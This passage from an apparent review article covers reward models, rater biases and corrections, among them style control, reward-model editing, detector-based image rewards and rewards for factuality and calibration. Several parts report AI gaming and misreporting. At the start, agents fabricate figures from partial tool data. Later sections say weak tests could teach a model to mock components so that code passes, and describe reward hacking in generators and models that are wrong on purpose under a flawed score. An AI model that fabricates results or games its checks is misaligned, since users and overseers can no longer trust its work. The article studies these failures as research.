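| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

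The agents often seem to have fabricated values without noticing that anything was wrong. When a tool returned partial or corrupted data, they repeated the request at most once in 91% of runs. Adding an instruction never to make up values lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate for partial data went from 38% to 40%. Preventing agents from reasoning before they acted raised the rate for partial data to 52%.

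The researchers also had a stronger model supervise the agents, with programs that checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' output. This cut fabrication to 10.8% overall but only to 32.1% for partial data. A total calculated from half the rows can be wrong even though it agrees with the rows the agent received.

These results are indirect evidence about whether newer models would repeat GPT-5's behaviour. The missing column produced an explicit error, and agents usually handled explicit errors better. When a tool reported that something was not found, the agents fabricated in 11.1% of runs. But that figure pools two older Llama models with DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents were free to explain the problem. The newer models also differed widely. Across all faults, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%, but DeepSeek-V4's rate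 was 27.2% when the data was partial.

### Explanations that do not involve raters

None of these studies of code traces the behaviour to raters' preferences. Developers also train coding models with verifiable rewards, which a program calculates by running the code against tests. If the tests are weak, such a reward could teach a model to replace a missing column or mock a difficult component so that the code runs and passes, whether or not anyone likes the result. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment shows that this can happen, since people accepted more wrong programs after the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests.

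Each behaviour may also have a simpler cause. An agent may use a mock because it has no access to the real database, or because the project's existing tests use mocks. It may report a wrong total because it did not notice that half the file was missing. Kaynar and colleagues' test with an added instruction suggests that the agent had not noticed, since an agent that knew its data was incomplete should have responded to the instruction.

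Users' approval could still play a part, as Twiss suspects. Testing this would require training two copies of the same model, one on code that users accepted and the other on code that passed thorough tests. If only the first learned to hide missing columns, users' approval would be the likely cause. But passing tests is an imperfect standard, because project maintainers reject some AI-written changes that pass every test.

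## Attempts to correct raters and reward models

Developers who want to keep raters' preferences as the reward can still try to reduce the influence of polish. Some change how raters work, while others adjust the scores, retrain or edit the reward model, or penalise specific faults during training. Most of these corrections weaken the preference they target, but researchers have less often tested whether they make outputs more accurate.

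### Slower and more careful ratings

Mannering and colleagues weakened raters' preference for attractive faces by changing the wording of the instructions, the only change they have tested so far. They also suggest having raters describe every picture in writing before ranking any, as ImageReward's raters did, and propose experiments with time limits and with separate scores for different qualities.

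Bharadwaj and colleagues had most of their raters choose between two answers, explain each choice in writing and judge no more than three pairs per feature. These raters usually rejected padding and jargon. Having to explain their choices may have helped them do so, but the experiment cannot show this because it had no group that chose without explaining.

Separate scores for accuracy and appeal would let a developer decide how much each should count. But the scores might not be fully independent, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers marked more factual errors in answers that were merely irrelevant.

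### Raters with search results

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured how much help with fact-checking improves raters' accuracy. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which high-quality raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. Crowdworkers without help were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker that searched the web.

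The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the crowdworkers' verdicts for these sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of about 72 crowdworkers. On the 280 hard sentences, individual crowdworkers without help were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3% (p = 0.023), and no other kind of help produced a significant overall gain. Crowdworkers who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the fact-checker was right, but did worse than those without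 help when it was wrong. Quotations without a verdict helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from crowdworkers who saw the quotations. Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, practised crowdworkers without help were right 82.7% of the time, and combining their votes with the fact-checker's verdicts raised accuracy to 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing crowdworkers the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

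Better raters could have raised accuracy only a little further. The fact-checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it was confident about, so even perfect verdicts on the other 280 would have brought overall accuracy to only about 93%.

This kind of checking is also slow. In the first round, crowdworkers averaged about 2.4 minutes per sentence, whereas the typical crowdworker in Hosking and colleagues' study spent less than three minutes on two whole answers. Jain and colleagues asked only whether a sentence was accurate, so they did not test whether people who check facts better also stop preferring the more polished of two answers.

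### Subtracting attractiveness from a score

Mannering and colleagues also tried correcting the scores of existing reward models. If a picture has a score S and a predicted attractiveness A between 0 and 1, its corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose the numbers β₀ and β₁ to minimise

loss = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The weight λ is eight times the variance of S. When attractive faces score too high, β₀ is negative. If β₀ were −2, a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 would lose 1.8 points and one at 0.4 would lose 0.8.

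For each image generator, the researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures and tested it on 9,000 others. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

Some correlation usually remains because the first term of the loss penalizes large changes. If scores and attractiveness followed normal distributions with correlation ρ, their mutual information would be −½ ln(1 − ρ²). If the first term is also averaged over pictures, the best correction would reduce a correlation of 0.33 to about 0.06, close to the reported result.

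The same attractiveness model supplied A for both the fitting and the test, so its mistakes would not show up in these figures. The correction also can't separate how attractive a face is from how well it is made. If a generator's attractive faces have fewer misshapen eyes, subtracting points for attractiveness penalises the better-made pictures. The researchers did not test whether the corrected scores pick out better-made faces, or whether steering a generator with them still makes unattractive faces attractive.

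Their prompts also never mentioned attractiveness. A developer would need to detect prompts that do ask for it and leave those scores uncorrected.

### Style control on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot leaderboards make a similar correction, called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the organisation added it to its leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. The method adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

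P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the strengths of the two chatbots. Each z measures how much their answers differ in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold passages. A regression on the votes estimates the strengths and the γ coefficients together. If longer answers tend to win whichever chatbot wrote them, the regression attributes that advantage to length rather than to the chatbots' strengths.

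LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so that a gap of 20 tokens matters more between short answers. The result is 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. LMSYS then normalises these values so that the coefficients are comparable.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If the features were normalised to a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than one from an equally strong chatbot would win about 56% of the time. With style control, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

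LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

LMSYS warns that length may correlate with quality. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and style control may then take away credit that the chatbot deserves. Style control also doesn't correct for errors that voters miss. If two answers about the village bridge have the same length and formatting, but one gives a false date, all four style terms are zero and a vote for the false answer counts in full.

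### Retraining with altered answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the reward models' training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models further on pairs in which the original chosen answer beat this altered one, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

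Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often. The answer with the added feature always lost in the new pairs, so the training left the models favouring both features less often than people did. GPT-4o also wrote the test answers, so the models may have partly learned to recognise its rewrites.

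### Editing a reward model

Fein and colleagues edit a reward model without retraining it. The model first turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and then calculates the score from h. To find the part of h that represents hedging, the researchers average h over answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure", subtract the average for the same answers without those words, and scale the result to length 1. If this direction is p, they replace h with

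h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p.

After the edit, each model gave higher scores to direct answers on questions it could answer correctly and to hedged answers on those it could not. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a later version of the general test, was 70.1% before the edits and averaged at least 69.3% after them.

The best edit strength varies between models. In one model, a full-strength edit raised the correlation between its preferred confidence label and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because that model's preference for confident labels had partly reflected its ability to answer correctly. The researchers also could not use the method to reduce a model's agreement with a user's wrong suggestions without reducing its agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

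BiasReducer, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, edits the weights w that turn h into a score:

w′ = w − s(w · C / C · C)C

C is the direction in which h tends to change as an attribute such as length increases. The strength of the edit is s. When the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, removing a direction from w has the same effect as removing it from h. The two methods therefore make the same kind of edit and differ mainly in how they choose it. BiasReducer learns to recognise a set of attributes from preference pairs and rewritten answers. For each attribute, it picks the strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on a validation set by more than a fixed amount. On a new dataset, it selects the attributes that most affect scores, without using labels that show which answers are better.

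BiasReducer also outperformed retraining in most cases. On leaderboard votes where style conflicts with the voters' choice, the five reward models agreed with the voters 32.8% of the time on average. BiasReducer's edits raised this to 50.8%, while retraining with an established method reached only 37.6%. On JudgeBiasBench, another test of such preferences, the edits raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 73.9%. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, the edited models still got about 39% of pairs wrong.

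Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models on the Mistral reward model, once with BiasReducer's edits and once without. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, giving quality from 1 to 10:

| Model and reward | Quality | Unnecessary length | Flattery | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
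| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward reduced padding and flattery without lowering judged quality. However, the test used only the Mistral model, which had the lowest original score on the hard part of RM-Bench. It also did not measure how confident or accurate the answers were.

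### When removing one preference strengthens another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting one preference can make training exploit another. This can happen because features of answers are related. For example, hedging takes extra words, so longer answers may be less confident.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for each unit of length and 1 for each unit of confidence. In the original model's answers, both features follow normal distributions with variance 1, and their covariance is −0.5. With the usual training objective, the changes in the averages are

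change in length = (length bonus − 0.5 × confidence bonus) / β

change in confidence = (confidence bonus − 0.5 × length bonus) / β

With β = 1, average length and average confidence both rise by 0.5. If a developer removes the length bonus, average length falls by 0.5 instead, but average confidence rises by 1. The length bonus had limited the rise in confidence by favouring longer answers, which hedge more.

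Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B on a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
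| Correct answers to TriviaQA questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in accuracy. But this does not show that greater confidence caused the additional wrong answers. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and answers that are 17% shorter may leave less room to work out a fact. A flat penalty per token is also cruder than the edits by Fein's and Liu's teams.

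The researchers also retested a published correction for length. Across all answers to a set of everyday prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a developer who picks the best of several answers compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the link with length was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, the correction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for the answers that one reward model selected. Fein and colleagues' edit did better, improving results for four of the five reward models.

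Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out such failures. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but start training from a different language model in each. Every possible test score is the same in all four, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. Yet one case ends in a clean success and another in better answers with a different bias. In the third, the correction introduces a new bias without improving the answers, and in the fourth it makes them worse.

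They propose that developers test a corrected reward by using it to train a model briefly, or to pick the best of many answers, starting from at least two different language models. The developers would then measure correctness and any changes in length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had worked without introducing new biases. Even these tests can rule out new biases only among the features that developers measure. Liu and colleagues later followed part of this advice by measuring length and flattery in their trained models' answers.

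### Checklists and vetoes for images

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combines a preference reward with checks for particular faults. The researchers, some of whom work at the company behind the Arena leaderboard, first trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on the preference reward alone. The reward kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the best saved version beat the original generator in only 51% of comparisons.

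They then added two rubrics. One covers whether the picture contains what the user requested, and the other whether it includes things the user would not want. The second applies only when the prompt calls for strict adherence, because some additions are acceptable in looser requests, such as flowers along an Impressionist country road. With both rubrics, the win rate rose to 64%.

The developers examined 205 of this version's failures and found two recurring faults, unrequested garbled text and excessive photorealism. For example, when a prompt asked for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, the original generator kept the style, but the trained one produced something closer to a photograph. The preference reward had pushed the generator towards a popular look instead of the one requested.

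It is hard to tell from one picture whether a cartoon has become too photographic, so a vision-language model compares the trained generator's picture with one the original generator made from the same prompt. ArtifactReward, by contrast, scores each picture on its own.

When the check finds a fault, it vetoes any positive preference reward:

corrected reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the standardised preference reward, and v is 1 if the check finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty picture with z = 1.2 receives a reward of 0, while one with z = −0.4 keeps −0.4. Avoiding the fault earns no bonus, so the generator cannot raise its reward just by satisfying the check. When the developers gave a bonus instead, the win rate was 53%, compared with 63% for the veto.

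The veto did not improve on the 64% from the rubrics alone, although more of the wins came from clean text and a better match with the prompt. Averaging the weights of the two trained generators gave the best result, 66%. On the public leaderboard, the combined generator scored about 1,202 points, compared with 1,133 for the original. Both results measure what a judge or voters preferred, but they don't show how often a request for a cartoon still produced something close to a photograph.

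### Why an unbiased preference score does not measure accuracy

In the invented bridge example, a correction that removes exactly the bonus for polish takes away the false answer's 1-point gain but leaves its 2-point loss with raters who notice the error. If 30% of raters notice it, the honest answer wins 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × σ(2), or 61%, of comparisons. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught only 9% of the errors in assertive answers, and if 9% of raters notice the error here, the honest answer wins 53%. If nobody notices, the two answers tie, and the corrected score doesn't reward a model for choosing the honest one.

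Correcting a score removes an influence on raters' choices but doesn't supply knowledge the raters lacked. Fein and colleagues' results on school mathematics problems are consistent with this. They had five reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to each problem, before and after an edit to reduce the effect of length on their scores. The edit cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

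## Rewarding fidelity directly

An alternative to correcting raters' scores is to base part of the reward on checking the output against evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as photographs, documents, known answers or the result of running a program. Each of these checks covers only part of what a user wants, so a model can learn to score well on the check while doing badly on the rest.

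### Training a generator to fool detectors

*RealGen* describes how to train an image generator to fool detectors of AI-generated pictures. The detectors learned from large collections of real and generated pictures, so the reward in effect compares each new picture with photographs in general. It adds up three scores:

- Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model, looks for visible faults such as greasy skin, malformed hands and unnatural background blur. Its score is the probability it gives to the answer "real" rather than "fake".
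- OmniAID looks for traces that people seldom notice, such as abnormal noise patterns. Its score is 1 minus the probability that the picture is fake.
- Long-CLIP measures how well the picture matches the prompt, which discourages the generator from ignoring a request in order to make something easier and more realistic.

For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures. The developers standardise each score within the group and add the results:

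advantage = sum over the three scores of (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A picture one standard deviation above average on both detectors and half a standard deviation below average on prompt match has an advantage of 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Training makes pictures with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. This algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

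The developers first used it to train a language model that rewrites users' prompts, leaving the image generator, Flux Dev, unchanged. The rewriter learned to add details of the scene, ask for flaws and append phrases such as "shot on iPhone". They then trained the generator while keeping the rewriter fixed.

To test the results, the researchers collected 1,000 real photographs and captions. GPT-5 compared generated pictures with real ones and chose the more realistic. The table also gives two scores that were not used in the reward, one from another detector, Effort, and one from GPT-5 checking for common faults. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more realistic pictures.

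| Generator | Chosen over real photographs | Effort | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.6% | 14.9 | 43.0 |
| Flux Dev trained on HPSv2.1 | 19.1% | 11.5 | 39.0 |
| Flux Dev trained on PickScore | 23.0% | 12.8 | 45.2 |
| Flux Krea | 37.6% | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Flux Dev trained on the detectors | 43.4% | 31.7 | 92.8 |
| The same, with rewritten prompts | 50.2% | 38.4 | 96.7 |

At 50%, GPT-5 does no better than guessing. The gains on Effort suggest the generator did more than learn the weaknesses of the two detectors in its reward. But Effort still rated the average picture as more likely fake than real, and GPT-5's choices may differ from people's.

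Training on the detectors increased realism and left the average HPSv3 score, a measure of appeal, almost unchanged at 13.6. With rewritten prompts, which produced the most realistic pictures, the score fell to 11.1, although the match with the prompt improved slightly. You would expect this fall if the rewritten prompts specify flaws and HPSv3 penalises them.

The detectors stay fixed during training, so a generator can keep exploiting any weakness it finds. It might learn to imitate a camera's noise without drawing better hands. A detector also scores one picture at a time, so, as with the average nose, a generator could give every user the same convincing face and still score well.

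In *NormGuard*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) use detectors to check the results rather than as part of the reward. They found that preference training makes a generator take steps 5% to 15% larger as it turns noise into a picture. Variation in brightness rose by 24% to 46%, producing harsh contrast and over-sharpened edges. They added a penalty that applies only when the steps are larger than the original model's. This improved quality as measured by other models, usually improved the detectors' realism scores, and kept most of the gain in preference scores. Because the generator had not trained against those detectors, their scores are better evidence of realism than a rise in the reward would be.

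### Discriminators that learn during training

Developers can also train a discriminator on the generator's own pictures, so that it learns that generator's particular faults. The qualities the discriminator scores highly depend on which pictures it compares with the generator's.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, train Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore while tracking the average PickScore of a set of reference pictures. If the generator's pictures start to score higher than the references, the researchers take this as a sign of reward hacking and retrain PickScore to favour the references. Another version replaces PickScore with a small classifier added to DINO, a vision model trained on pictures without human ratings. The classifier learns to tell reference pictures from generated ones.

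Twelve expert raters preferred the image quality of the retrained-PickScore version to that of the version trained with ordinary PickScore in 70.0% of comparisons, although the two reached almost the same PickScore. They preferred the aesthetics of the DINO version to those of the original generator 72.4% of the time.

But the researchers made the reference pictures with another generator, Qwen-Image, rather than using photographs. *RealGen* criticises Qwen-Image for producing overly smooth skin. Their reward therefore trains one generator to resemble another and cannot remove faults that the two share. When they used anime or science-fiction pictures as references instead, the trained generator's images shifted towards those styles.

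Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, use real photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories such as koalas and buses. If D is the discriminator's probability that a picture is real, the reward is

reward = ln(D / (1 − D))

If the discriminator is perfect and was trained on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, the reward equals ln(q/p), where q is how common a given picture is among photographs and p is how common it is among the generator's outputs. Training with the usual objective and β = 1 multiplies p by e^reward, which is q/p, so the result is q.

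Suppose 80% of a generator's portraits have smooth skin, compared with 40% of photographs. Smooth portraits get a reward of ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69, and the others get ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. Training changes the share of smooth portraits to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% and the share of others to 0.2 × 3 = 60%, which matches the photographs. A preference reward for smooth skin has no such target, so it would push the share of smooth portraits above 80%.

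A discriminator reward can still overshoot if developers weight it too heavily. With β = 0.5, the factors in the example become 0.25 and 9, and only 10% of portraits have smooth skin. Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that real training, which never reaches the ideal solution, worked best with the reward multiplied by 5 to 10. At 20 the pictures became less varied, and at 40 the generator collapsed onto whatever scored well.

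On one generator, SiT, the method reduced the Fréchet distance between generated images and real photographs from 9.38 to 2.62. Four preference models also gave higher average scores to every generator the researchers tested, although none of those models had been used as a reward. Some of what raters like is evidently realism that ordinary training had not achieved.

A discriminator can be accurate and still make a poor reward. One that the researchers trained from scratch recognised generated pictures 95% of the time, but it led to worse results than a simple classifier using DINO's features. The discriminator may have relied on tiny traces unrelated to what a picture shows. Using DINO's features helps avoid this, but training then cannot correct any fault that those features do not capture.

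### Portraits of celebrities

*PortraitGen* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two rewards for pictures of people. The first, OmniReward, is a model trained to predict professional annotators' ratings of portraits. The annotators rated content, clarity, lighting and colour, and composition from 0 to 2, and a portrait with AI faults got 0 for content. The second, AI-Portrait, compares two pictures and picks the one that looks more artificial. It was trained on 10,000 photographs, each paired with three generated versions, and identified the generated picture in about 96% of test pairs.

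During training, the generator makes eleven pictures for a prompt, and the researchers add a real photograph that fits the prompt. AI-Portrait compares every pair, and each picture's score is the share of the other eleven that look more artificial. A picture that looks less artificial than eight of the others scores 8/11, or 0.73. The researchers also run the generator backwards from the photograph to noise, which lets the training algorithm raise the probability of similar pictures.

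Training on the two new rewards without the photograph lowered Flux Dev's average content score from 0.63 to 0.51. Li and colleagues explain that the generator's pictures were too alike for the rewards to distinguish, and they call the result reward hacking. But content was part of the reward, so the drop could also mean that training failed. With the photograph added, training gave a score of 0.61 using older rewards and 0.97 using both new ones.

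This comparison uses OmniReward both to train the generator and to grade its pictures. Scores from models that were not part of the reward barely changed, with a measure of structural coherence, for example, rising from 3.79 to 3.83. Five students compared 100 pairs of pictures and preferred PortraitGen's for realism, aesthetics and match with the prompt, but five people are too few to establish how large the improvement is.

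Li and colleagues also retrained Flux Dev with *RealGen*'s method on their own data. The retrained model reached 0.73 for content but lost clarity and still produced distorted limbs. The test favours their own method because it used their reward model, but it suggests that training a model to fool a detector is not enough to get hands right.

Real photographs can be polished too. OmniReward learned mainly from celebrity street photography and magazine portraits, in which make-up, lighting and retouching are common. During training, the researchers added social media photographs that they had selected for quality. A generator that matches all these photographs perfectly will still make people look more glamorous than they usually do. *RealGen* has a similar problem, because most of its training photographs come from HPDv3, for which Ma and colleagues kept only the top tenth by aesthetic score.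 To match the faces of ordinary people, developers would need photographs that nobody had chosen for their looks.

These rewards also don't check whether an image matches a particular real scene. If someone asks for a picture of the village bridge, a realistic image of a bridge that never existed can pass every detector. A developer could catch the mistake by comparing the output with a photograph of the actual bridge, but few requests come with one.

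### Checking an answer claim by claim

For text, a developer can compare individual claims with documents. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters this way. A tool called VeriScore splits an answer into claims, searches Google for evidence on each one, and uses a language model to decide whether the evidence supports it. If F of the answer's T claims have support, the reward is

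reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × J

J is 1 if a model judge ranks the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The middle term rewards detail. An answer in the wrong format receives −1.

Without the other two terms, a model could score higher by saying less. An answer with three supported claims out of three scores 3/4 = 0.75, while one with 30 out of 45 scores 30/46 = 0.65. Rewarding detail, however, can lead the model to add irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

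The researchers trained the model with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's to find the win rate.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
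| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

GPT-4o judged these answers less useful after training on accuracy alone, although they were no less detailed. Also rewarding detail produced the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant facts. Including the judge in the reward raised the win rate above 50% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

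All of these figures come from automatic checks, and the researchers did not have people check the answers. They used a different version of VeriScore for the final test, which makes it less likely that the model had just learned the quirks of one checker. A false claim can still pass if a website repeats the mistake.

### Penalising any contradiction

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a simpler check. They retrieve passages relevant to an answer from web pages saved in advance, and a language model looks for contradictions between the passages and the answer. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 if it finds none.

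In the bridge example, suppose the passages include both parish records. An answer that states 1742 earns 0, however well it reads, because it contradicts the record for 1751, while an answer that reports the conflict earns 1. But if the search finds only the record for 1742, the answer that confidently states 1742 also earns 1.

An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so a model that refused every question would have a perfect reward. The term that keeps the model close to its starting point makes this less likely. As the reward is the same for correct answers and refusals, ideal training preserves the ratio between them while it removes wrong answers. An invented example shows the effect:

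| Question | Before: right / wrong / "I don't know" | After: right / wrong / "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% / 5% / 5% | 95% / 0% / 5% |
| Obscure | 2% / 93% / 5% | 29% / 0% / 71% |

Ideally, the model refuses mainly where it used to be wrong. Training that drifted from this could still produce too many refusals. The researchers stopped a run if the model's score on any of ten tests of general ability fell by more than 10%.

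In their main experiment, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the share of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims barely changed. When the model could say it didn't know, it gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers to questions about obscure facts and 21.7% fewer to hard science questions. Its accuracy when told to guess was mostly unchanged. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model rewarded for the share of its claims that were supported. The 22.8% drop is consistent with the low win rates that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found when their reward omitted the judge.

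The reward gives no partial credit, so an answer with one error in fifty claims earns the same as one with twenty-five errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that this makes the reward harder to game by changing an answer's style. But a false claim still passes if the passages do not mention its subject.

Both rewards have become standard points of comparison, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) tests its own method against them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance and a model that scores truthfulness, without searching the web during training. An answer can lose points for making false claims and for leaving out relevant facts.

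### Rewarding honest confidence

A factual check can show that an answer is wrong, but the model should also lose more for a confident error than for a hedged one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. They then compare the answer with a known correct one. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

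reward = a − (q − a)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. Suppose the model dates a bridge to 1742, but the correct date is 1751. If the model stated 95% confidence, its Brier score is 0.95² ≈ 0.90, so its reward is −0.90. If it stated 30% confidence, its Brier score is 0.09 and its reward is −0.09. A reward for correctness alone would be 0 in both cases.

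Hedging every answer doesn't maximize reward either, because a correct answer earns 0.998 at 95% confidence but only 0.51 at 30%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model earns the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of exactly p. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term is essential because, on the Brier score alone, a model can get the best possible result by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this outcome in a small Qwen model, which had almost perfect calibration and an accuracy of about zero after training on the Brier score alone. When the correctness term was included in training, the model answered 63% of the same questions correctly.

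Some other penalties fail even with the correctness term. If developers replace the Brier score with the logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 + ln(0.5) = −0.19 on average. A wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an average gap of 0.37 between stated confidence and accuracy. Adding the Brier term to the reward reduced the gap to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%. The improvement carried over only partly to six sets of questions on other subjects, where the gap was 0.21 with the Brier term, 0.46 with training on correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model.

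*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. Neither method directly rewards cautious wording. Damani and colleagues' model states its confidence as a number in a separate field, so its prose could still sound certain. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most errors in text with an assertive tone. The method also needs an answer key. It could not score the original bridge question, because nobody knows the right date.

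### Waiting for the outcome

The quality of advice may depend on what happens after the user follows it. *RLHS* uses a simulated shop to test feedback given at that later point. A chatbot knows the features of three products, and a customer, played by a larger language model, has to ask about them. The customer then buys one or leaves. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when a $400 model would do scores 0.8.

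In one version, the customer compares two conversations as soon as they end. In the other, the customer first learns something about how the purchase turned out, such as whether the product had the feature. The researchers trained separate chatbots on the choices from each version. Customers' satisfaction rose during training in both cases, but the true value of their purchases fell below zero with immediate feedback and rose with later feedback.

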